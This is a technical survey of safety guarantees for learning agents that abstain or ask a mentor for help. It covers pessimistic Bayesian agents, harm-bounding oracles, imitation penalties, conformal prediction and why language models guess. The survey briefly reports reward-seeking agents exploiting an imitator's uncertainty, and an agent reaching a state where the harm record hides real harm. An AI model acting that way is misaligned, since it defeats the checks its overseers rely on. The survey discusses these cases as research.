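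Nearly every failure so far came from leaving the true rule out of H, so using a class that contains every computable world seems a good way to prevent them. This class is countably infinite, so a prior can give every member some weight. Realizability then requires only that the real world follows some computable law, possibly with randomness. That is much easier to believe than that a designer's list of 100 hypotheses includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter call the assumption "innocuous" for this class. Their theorems also show that the agent's requests for help fade over time, so it appears to avoid both main problems with KWIK, misspecification and endless abstention.

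No computer can run this agent, though, and the obstacle is more than a lack of speed. Take any learner that a computer can run and that guesses whether a light will flash next. There is a computable world that runs the same learner on the same history and then does the opposite of what it guessed. The learner is wrong every time in that world, so it can't have learned from a class that contains all computable worlds. ∎

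A real agent therefore has to use a smaller class, such as the worlds that a program can simulate within some time limit. Cohen and Hutter's theorems cover such classes, provided the class contains the true world. But an agent that runs all of these simulations needs more time than any one of them, and the agent is part of the world. A world-model takes the agent's actions as given, but it has to predict everything else that depends on the agent's computation, such as the heat of its processor or the behaviour of a second copy of the agent. An exact model of that world can exceed the time limit and so fall outside the class.

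The agent's pessimism doesn't protect it in this case, because a posterior can concentrate on wrong models. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% hypothesis reaches a probability above 99% after about 20 flips on average. An agent with β set to 99% then considers only that hypothesis, so its worst case is the prediction of one wrong model.

Even if the agent's model class contains the real world, β may have to be impractically close to 1. Under a prior that favours simple worlds, a doomed world that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so limiting the risk to 1% requires 1 − β to be below about 10⁻³⁰³. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor can act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a posterior that gives the real world a large weight. This helps with the bits that describe the real world, but not with those that describe E,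 because no data collected before E can separate the doomed world from the real one. If E takes 20 extra bits to describe, 1 − β still has to be about 10⁻⁸, and if it takes 200, about 6 × 10⁻⁶³.

An agent that pessimistic is also wary of harmless novelties. There are about a million 20-bit descriptions, and for each event they describe that hasn't happened yet, the agent has to allow for a world in which that event is fatal. It won't try a new medicine or a new tool until the mentor has done so. Its requests for help eventually taper off, but Cohen and Hutter give no limit on their number, and note that nobody has found finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general. They concede that the agent is intractable except with very simple model classes, and hope that better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning will bring some of its safety to practical systems.

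### Bounding the probability of harm

A system could use the same idea to check actions that another system proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom is right. If they vote on whether an action is harmful, the member with the correct theory may lose. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of the probability of harm, the true probability can't exceed that estimate. Since some theories are more plausible than others, the paper weights each one by its posterior probability.

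Let τ stand for a theory and τ* for the true one. For an action x and data D, the cautious theory τ̃ is the one with the largest product

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D).

If the data are independent draws from τ*, and τ* has a positive prior probability, then after some finite number of observations

P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D).

The proof takes two steps. With enough data, the true theory gets the highest posterior probability and keeps it. From then on, τ̃ has at most the posterior of τ*, yet its product is at least as large, so its estimate of harm must be at least as high. ∎

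For example, suppose three theories have posteriors of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the probability of harm under each is 1%, 10% and 80%, respectively. The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 7.2%. Multiplying each posterior by its probability of harm gives 0.7%, 2.5% and 4%, so the third theory is the cautious one and the bound is 80%. If the first theory is true, the system rejects an action that had only a 1% chance of causing harm.

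Nobody can observe when the data have become sufficient. Suppose a false theory has a posterior of 94% and puts the probability of harm at 10%, while the true theory has a posterior of 6% and puts it at 90%. The false theory has the larger product of posterior and harm probability, so the system reports a bound of 10% when the true probability is 90%. An agent's data are also rarely independent, so Bengio and colleagues derive a second kind of bound that doesn't require independence. The inequality behind Cohen and Hutter's proof gives one such bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, so the highest harm estimate among all theories at or above that level is a valid upper bound at every step. To use it, the designer has to know a lower limit on the true theory's prior. If that limit is one in a million and δ is 1%, any theory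 with a posterior of at least 10⁻⁸ can block an action if its harm estimate is high enough.

All of these bounds require the true theory to have some prior weight. Bengio and colleagues note that when it has none, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. But the bound then applies only to the probability of harm those theories predict, and a theory can be close to the truth overall while badly wrong about a rare disaster. Suppose each observation includes a fair coin flip and an independent 0.1% chance of harm. One theory is right about the coin but puts the chance of harm at one in a million. A second theory assigns a 60% chance to heads and the correct chance to harm. The first has a divergence of about 0.006 and the second about 0.020, so the posterior concentrates on the first, which understates the chance of harm by a factor of 1,000.

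The system also needs a reliable record of harm to learn from. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that finds an unusual state in which the record shows no harm even though harm has occurred.

### Why imitation is a weak limit in new situations

Another way to keep an agent safe is to penalize it for behaving differently from a trusted person. Developers measure the difference as the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a base policy, usually a model trained to imitate that person. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), this is less robust if the imitator is Bayesian, because in unfamiliar situations the imitator isn't confident enough to rule out actions the person would never take. An agent seeking high reward can exploit that uncertainty.

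The penalty can be much weaker in unfamiliar situations. An agent that is certain to take an action incurs a penalty of ln(1/p), where p is the probability of that action under the base policy, which imitates a person. If the person would take some reckless action with probability 10⁻¹² and the imitator matched that probability, the penalty would be about 28, which might be enough to prevent the action. In a situation unlike any in its training data, the imitator may give the same action a probability of 1%, and then the penalty is only 4.6.

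The remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible model of the person. If one model gives two actions 60% and 40%, and another gives them 20% and 80%, the imitator gives them 20% and 40% and asks for help the remaining 40% of the time. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so the penalty for departing from the imitator is at least as strong as a penalty for departing from the person's actual behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* sums up the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do".

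In a very unfamiliar situation, plausible models may differ so much that every policy incurs a large penalty. The agent then has to keep asking for help, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* acknowledges as a possible drawback. The guarantee still requires the model class to include a correct model of the person.

### Relying on similar situations

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues objected to the Bayesian approach because it needs a prior that contains the true world, or something close to it, and a posterior that a computer can calculate. They assume instead that knowledge transfers between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If an agent in situation x copies what the mentor did in situation x′, rather than what the mentor would do in x, they assume its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant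 L. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking the mentor.

Local generalization alone is not enough. In the construction behind the impossibility result, each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, and that interval is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe at every point, and the mentor knows which. The other is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about the others.

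Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million actions with 100 requests for help. It can know the safe action in at most 100 sections, so it guesses wrong about 495,000 times. A wrong action causes a catastrophe about once in 40,000 times on average, so the agent's chance of avoiding every catastrophe is about four in a million. If an agent's request rate goes to zero as the run gets longer, a suitable number of sections makes catastrophe almost certain.

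The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is learnable without catastrophes, such as one with a finite Littlestone dimension. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a general recipe:

1. An ordinary learner, trained on requests the agent makes at random times, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the situations it has stored and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took that action.
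3. If this situation is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor does, and stores the new situation.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

This agent will still make mistakes, but the distance check limits the harm that each one does. When the learner proposes a wrong action and the agent takes it, the mentor took the same action in a situation at most ε away, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. If the learner makes R mistakes, the total added risk is at most LεR. ∎

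For a million steps with one-dimensional situations, L = 1 and a class of Littlestone dimension 1, the recommended settings are ε = 0.001 and about 31,600 random requests. The learner then makes at most about 32 mistakes on average, so the agent's added risk of catastrophe is at most about 3.2%. As the run gets longer, this risk and the rate of requests approach zero.

The rate of requests for help can fall extremely slowly, because the agent has to ask about situations throughout the space before everything looks familiar. If situations have n dimensions, the number of requests over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The following figures ignore constants.

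| Dimensions | Requests in a million steps | Steps until requests average 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely sublinear when n is large and suggest that collecting examples in advance could reduce the number of requests.

The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to reward in environments with irreversible changes. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have received from the same starting point. The agent and the mentor can be treated as two runs of the same environment that begin together. When the agent makes a mistake, local generalization limits the chance that the runs diverge at that step to Lε, so the chance that they ever diverge is at most LεR. Even if the agent gets no reward after the runs diverge, its expected loss over T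 steps is at most T·LεR, plus at most one point for each mistake it makes while the runs are still together. With the settings above, this loss becomes a vanishing fraction of T. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

The agent needs no model of the world, but it still depends on realizability, because the mentor's policy has to be in the agent's policy class. If the best policy in the class differs from the mentor's in 1% of a million steps, the agent may make 10,000 mistakes or more. The risk from each mistake is still at most 0.1%, but these limits add up to more than 100%, so they no longer limit the total risk.

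Local generalization can also fail. Plaut and colleagues consider a spot on an X-ray that becomes much more dangerous once it is over 3 mm wide. An agent that measured distance by size alone would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same and wouldn't ask for help. It needs a measure that places them far apart, so someone must already know that the threshold matters. The agent doesn't have to know L or how the measure works, but it has to calculate distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which doesn't exist. They show that without local generalization, an agent can't reliably avoid catastrophe even when the mentor's class has a finite VC dimension and no adversary can concentrate the inputs on a few situations.

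### The limits of the mentor

The guarantees are limited by how safe the mentor is, meaning the person who answers the agent's requests for help. If a mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9999% at each step, the chance of avoiding it for a million steps is about 37%, and an agent that does nearly as well as the mentor may do no better. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

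A wrong answer from the mentor can also do lasting damage to what the agent learns. Plaut and colleagues' agent stores the answer and relies on it in similar situations. Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't cover events the mentor has already caused, so it doesn't rule out the agent causing them again.

All three models assume that the mentor acts or answers before anything else happens. A car at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres while its human driver takes two seconds to respond. Under local generalization, a late answer adds a risk of up to L times the distance between the old situation and the new one. An agent with slow mentors therefore needs a safe way to wait, but waiting may be dangerous too if the agent is a surgical robot in the middle of an operation.

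The hardest cases are those the mentor doesn't understand either. Cohen and Hutter argue that we might trust a person not to cause a complicated disaster without trusting that person to recognize the steps that lead to it. This is a reason to have the mentor choose actions instead of approving the agent's plans. But the mentor's habits are a good guide only in situations people normally face, and an agent that outperforms its mentor may create unfamiliar ones. A doctor, for example, might be asked to treat a disease they have never seen. None of these models lets the mentor answer "I don't know", and Kosoy's agent would take the doctor's guess as proof that the treatment is safe.

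Designers could add "stop" to the list of actions and train mentors to choose it when they are out of their depth, as long as stopping is safe. Plaut and colleagues are also interested in agents that become cautious without a mentor, by learning from experiences that are bad but not fatal, as a person is more careful about food after getting food poisoning. This can help only if the agent has such experiences before it makes an irreversible mistake, and in Kosoy's two-state example the first mistake is irreversible.

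## Average-error guarantees and what large language models achieve

When a single mistake does little lasting harm, as with a misfiled email, a designer may accept some mistakes as long as they are rare on average. Several methods can guarantee this without assuming that any hypothesis is correct. They can be added to any trained model, including a neural network whose hypothesis class is far too large to enumerate.

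### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the predictions of an existing model. Suppose a model predicts journey times, and the designer wants the true time to fall within the margin at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a simple version:

1. Train the model on one part of the data.
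2. Run it on n other examples, and record how far each prediction is from the true value.
3. Find the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the permitted failure rate.
4. For a new input, output the interval that extends this far on either side of the model's prediction.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 minutes and the model predicts a 40-minute journey, the output is "between 28 and 52 minutes".

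The guarantee requires the n examples and the new one to be exchangeable. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines this to mean that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a fixed source satisfy this condition.

The proof needs only the ranks of the errors, a step that *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) states as a separate lemma. By exchangeability, the new example's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors. The interval misses the true value only if the new error is larger than at least k of the others, which puts it among the n + 1 − k largest. This has probability at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α. ∎

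The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model makes larger errors on the n examples, so the intervals are wider and can even be infinite. The same method works for classification, where it outputs a set of labels. A learner can use the method to answer only when the set contains a single label or the interval is narrow enough, and abstain otherwise. If the model is poor, this learner abstains nearly all the time.

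The permitted failure rate α applies to all inputs, not just to those the learner answers. If α is 5% and the learner answers only 10% of inputs, up to half of its answers can be wrong.

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds even with a wrong model, provided that future inputs resemble past ones, whereas KWIK's holds for arbitrary inputs but only if the model is right. Suppose all 99 journeys took place in summer. On the first day of snow, most journeys take half an hour longer than predicted, so the 12-minute margin usually fails, and the method gives no warning. A KWIK learner would abstain on the first snowy journey if its remaining hypotheses disagreed about the effect of snow. If none of them accounted for weather, it too would give a wrong prediction instead of abstaining.

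Agents rarely have exchangeable inputs, because their actions affect what they see next. For data that aren't exchangeable, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee of 1 − α minus three error terms. If these terms add up to 4 percentage points, a 90% guarantee becomes 86%. To use this result, the designer has to know how large the terms can be.

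### How an average can hide a rare group

Suppose a medical system has an error rate of 1% over 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have a rare condition.

| Patients | Number | Wrong predictions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 9,900 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Rare condition | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

The system satisfies a 1% guarantee even though it is wrong about half the patients with the rare condition. It could be wrong about all 100 of them and still satisfy the guarantee if it made no other errors. In general, when the average error rate is at most α, a group that makes up a fraction g of the inputs can have an error rate as high as α/g.

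The designer can instead calibrate the system separately for each group, and the same proof then applies within each one. But with α = 1%, conformal prediction can only output "any value is possible" for a group until it has at least 99 examples from that group. For a condition that affects 1% of patients, collecting 99 examples takes about 9,900 patients. If the groups are all the combinations of 20 yes-or-no features, there are over a million groups, and the system needs more than 100 million examples.

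The designer must also know in advance which groups matter. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) notes that no conformal method can in general guarantee the same coverage for every exact input.

### Answering only above a confidence threshold

A designer usually cares about the error rate among the questions a system answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to control this rate for a trained network by choosing a confidence threshold. The network gives each input a confidence score, such as the largest probability it assigns to any label, and abstains if the score is below the threshold.

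Their algorithm tries about log₂ m thresholds on m labelled examples that the network hasn't seen. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the answered examples and computes an upper limit on the true error rate. If the true rate were equal to this limit, the probability of seeing so few errors would be small. The algorithm searches for the threshold that lets the network answer the most inputs while keeping the limit below the target.

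Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified about 93.5% of the images correctly when it answered every time. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it.

| Target error rate | Test images answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
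| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

They state that their limits hold with 99.9% probability, but their numbers don't support this. For the 1% target, the network made about 31 errors on the roughly 3,900 images it answered while the algorithm was choosing the threshold. By their formula, the upper limit should be about 1.5%, but they print 0.99%. The 0.92% error rate on the test images is still a valid measurement. The same check is needed for their claim of a guaranteed 2% error rate on the larger ImageNet collection with almost 60% of images answered. For that claim, an answer counts as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses.

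A poor model has to abstain more, and so does a model with a poor confidence score. To certify an error rate of 1% with 99.9% confidence, the network has to answer at least 943 of the 5,000 images without an error, or more if it makes any. If the scores were random, a network that is wrong 6.5% of the time would typically make its first error within about 15 images. No threshold would then meet the target, so the network would have to abstain on everything. Like conformal prediction, the method assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the examples.

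### An error limit for any sequence of inputs

Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, in *SafePredict*, make no assumption about either the model or the data. In each round, their algorithm passes on the model's prediction with probability w and otherwise abstains. It then sees the true label, whether or not it abstained, and multiplies the odds of answering, w/(1 − w), by

e^(η(ε − ℓ)),

where ε is the target error rate, ℓ is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and η controls how fast the odds change. With ε = 1%, one error cancels the effect of 99 correct predictions. The odds therefore rise in the long run only if the model's error rate is below 1%.

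Kocak and colleagues prove that if the algorithm starts with even odds and η is chosen well, the expected number of errors divided by the expected number of answers, A, is at most

ε + 2(1 − ε)√(V ln 2)/A,

where V is the sum of w(1 − w) over all rounds and is never more than A. The best η depends on V, which nobody knows in advance, and adjusting η during the run makes the second term about 3.4 times larger. For ε = 1%, the guaranteed limit could be as high as 6.6% after 10,000 answers and 1.6% after a million. It is tighter if w stays close to 0 or 1, since V is then small.

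If the model's long-run error rate is below ε, the expected number of abstentions is finite. If the rate stays above ε, SafePredict abstains almost all the time. If the model has an error rate of 50% for 1,000 rounds and then improves, the odds of answering would take 49,000 rounds without an error to recover. Kocak and colleagues therefore add a small amount to the probability of answering in each round, so that it never gets too close to zero.

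SafePredict decides whether to abstain based on the model's past errors, not the current input. With a 1% error target, it would almost always abstain for the CIFAR-10 network, which is wrong 6.5% of the time. A confidence threshold lets the same network answer on more than three quarters of the images. Combining SafePredict with a confidence-based method reduced abstentions in many of Kocak and colleagues' experiments. SafePredict's need for a label in every round is harder to avoid, and the KWIK protocol doesn't provide a label every round.

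### Putting a price on abstention

Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, charge the learner 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed cost c for an abstention. The learner has a list of K experts, each of which may answer or abstain on any input. Its regret is the difference between its own total cost and that of the expert who turns out to be best over the whole run. Their algorithm keeps the expected regret over T rounds to at most

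√(2(c² + 1)T ln K),

even if an adversary chooses the inputs and labels.

Suppose there are 2,000 experts, one of whom always abstains, and c is 0.01. Over a million rounds, that expert's loss is 10,000, and the regret is at most about 3,900. The learner's expected loss is therefore at most about 13,900, so its expected number of mistakes is at most about 1.4% of rounds. If all the other experts are poor, the learner can stay within this limit only by abstaining in most rounds.

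With c = 0.01, one mistake is penalized as much as 100 abstentions. Cortes and colleagues observe that KWIK would be a special case of their setting, with an infinite penalty for mistakes, if their learner saw the label in every round. Their learner sees the label only after it answers, whereas a KWIK learner sees it only after it abstains.

In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) keep KWIK's rule that labels arrive only after an abstention. Their example is a small device that can either classify an input itself or send it to an accurate but resource-intensive model on a server. They count mistakes and abstentions separately rather than setting a penalty for abstaining. The learner has N classifiers, each of which may abstain on some inputs, and one of which always abstains. They compare the learner with f*, the classifier that abstains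 least often among those that make no mistakes during the run. There is always at least one such classifier, because the one that always abstains makes no mistakes.

As in enumeration, the learner keeps a list of the classifiers it hasn't seen make a mistake. If they all give the same output, the learner gives that output, even if it is ⊥. If they differ, it abstains with probability p and otherwise gives any answer that one of them gives.

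The average performance is easy to work out. The learner never deletes f*, so it can make a mistake only when the remaining classifiers differ. The random abstentions then work like the audits of confident predictions, so on average a classifier can mislead the learner at most (1 − p)/p times before the learner deletes it. The expected number of mistakes is at most (N − 1)(1 − p)/p, and the learner abstains at most pT more times than f* on average. ∎

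For 100 classifiers, a million rounds and p = 1%, these limits are 9,801 mistakes and 10,000 extra abstentions. Gangrade and colleagues' own limit on mistakes, which holds with high probability instead of on average, is much larger for these values. They prove that no learner can improve on how the tradeoff between mistakes and extra abstentions grows with the number of rounds, T.

This guarantee needs no correct model and holds under the KWIK protocol, even against an adversary that reacts to the learner. But if every classifier that answers is sometimes wrong, f* is the one that always abstains, so the abstentions may never end. By this standard, a classifier that makes one error in a million rounds is no better than a useless one. Gangrade and colleagues found no error-free classifier among the 600 in their experiments, so they deleted only those that exceeded a small error allowance.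 They leave the analysis of that version open.

### Why language models guess

A language model can answer "I don't know", but its training may do little to encourage that answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain part of the problem statistically. They begin with base models, which learn only to imitate a large collection of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of the argument that didn't cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

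A base model that imitates text well will state birthdays for people it has never read about roughly as often as real text does. Because birthdays follow no pattern, nearly all of these dates will be wrong. The share of such statements is the missing mass. By the Good-Turing estimate, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

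The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. It gives a lower limit of about 18% with 100 million birthday facts in the training data, but only about 8% with a million. It also subtracts a calibration error, δ, which measures one way the model's output differs from real text.

The general result compares producing true statements with recognizing them. Let there be |V| plausible true statements and |E| plausible false ones. We can use the model as a classifier that calls a statement true if the model would produce it with probability above 1/|E|. Suppose we test this classifier on a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from real text and half are random false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that

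model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here, δ is the difference between how often the model and real text produce statements above the threshold.

Twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of real text that it calls false plus the share of false statements that it calls true. Each false statement that it calls true has a probability above 1/|E|, so the second share is at most the probability that the model produces one of them. The first share is at most δ more than the probability that the model produces a statement below the threshold. Such a statement is either false or one of at most |V| true ones, whose combined probability is at most |V|/|E|. The two shares therefore add up to at most the model's error rate plus |V|/|E| + δ. ∎

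No classifier can do much better than chance on birthdays that never appeared in training, so its error rate on them is close to one half. This puts the lower limit on the model's error rate close to 100%. A model that always says "I don't know" avoids these errors, but it has a large δ because its output is very different from real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training on text tends to make δ small. They also stress that the result doesn't mean finished products must make errors. For example, a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know" never makes things up.

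Refining a base model into an assistant could teach it to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On those benchmarks, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right.

They propose that test instructions state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects

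p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 50% and 9 points for t = 90%. (For t = 75% they print a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) As t approaches 100%, the penalty grows without limit and the rule approaches KWIK's requirement. For any lower t, a model that follows the rule perfectly can still give wrong answers.

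### How often language models abstain in tests

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

o4-mini seems slightly better on accuracy alone, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. The newer model abstained on more than half the questions, and more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. With a confidence target of 50%, it would score −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51. A model that always said "I don't know" would score 0, which is higher than both.

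Instructions to abstain can help a great deal when the question comes with the evidence needed to answer it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 items, some of which had missing or conflicting evidence. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, but abstained on 10% of the items they could have answered. GPT-3.5-turbo still answered 6% of items wrongly, or 4% when the instruction was combined with another safeguard. With the combined method, the three models responded correctly to 96–98% of items, counting correct abstentions.

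If a model makes no errors on 50 random items, the formula for audits gives an upper bound of nearly 6% on its true error rate, at 95% confidence. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) used ten open models from five families to investigate why language models answer when they should abstain.

All of these figures are measurements, not formal guarantees. OpenAI's figures come from two small models in 2025, and the rates may be very different for newer models or other questions.

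### Adding a guarantee to a language model

A developer could use conformal prediction to limit how often a language model gives a wrong answer. The model first answers n questions that weren't in its training data, and a judge marks each answer right or wrong. The developer also needs a confidence score. For example, the model could answer each question ten times, and the score would be the share of responses that agree with the most common one.

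Each wrong answer keeps its confidence score, and each right answer gets a score of −1, below any possible confidence. The developer sorts these n numbers and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, with k as before. From then on, the model answers only when its confidence is above this threshold. A wrong answer to a new question would then need a score above the k-th smallest, which by the earlier proof has probability at most α. ∎

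With 999 questions and α = 5%, k is 950, so the threshold is the 50th highest of the 999 scores. If the model was wrong on 300 questions, the threshold is the confidence of its 50th most confident wrong answer. If all ten responses agreed on at least 50 of those wrong answers, the threshold is 100%, so no answer can exceed it and the model always abstains. The guarantee still holds, but the method makes a model that is often confidently wrong useless.

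As with other conformal methods, the 5% limit is on wrong answers as a share of all questions asked, so if the model answers only a fifth of the questions, up to a quarter of its answers may be wrong. To limit the error rate among answers instead, the developer can choose the threshold with Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm.

Both methods need future questions to be exchangeable with the 999. This assumption fails if users move on to new topics, or if someone finds a question that the model confidently gets wrong and asks it repeatedly. It can also fail within a conversation, because follow-up questions depend on the model's earlier answers. The developer has to set the threshold again after each change to the model.

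The judge has to be reliable too. Kalai and colleagues point out that several benchmarks use language models as judges, which may sometimes accept a confident wrong answer. If the judge marks a wrong answer as right on 2% of questions, the real limit on wrong answers is 7% instead of 5%.
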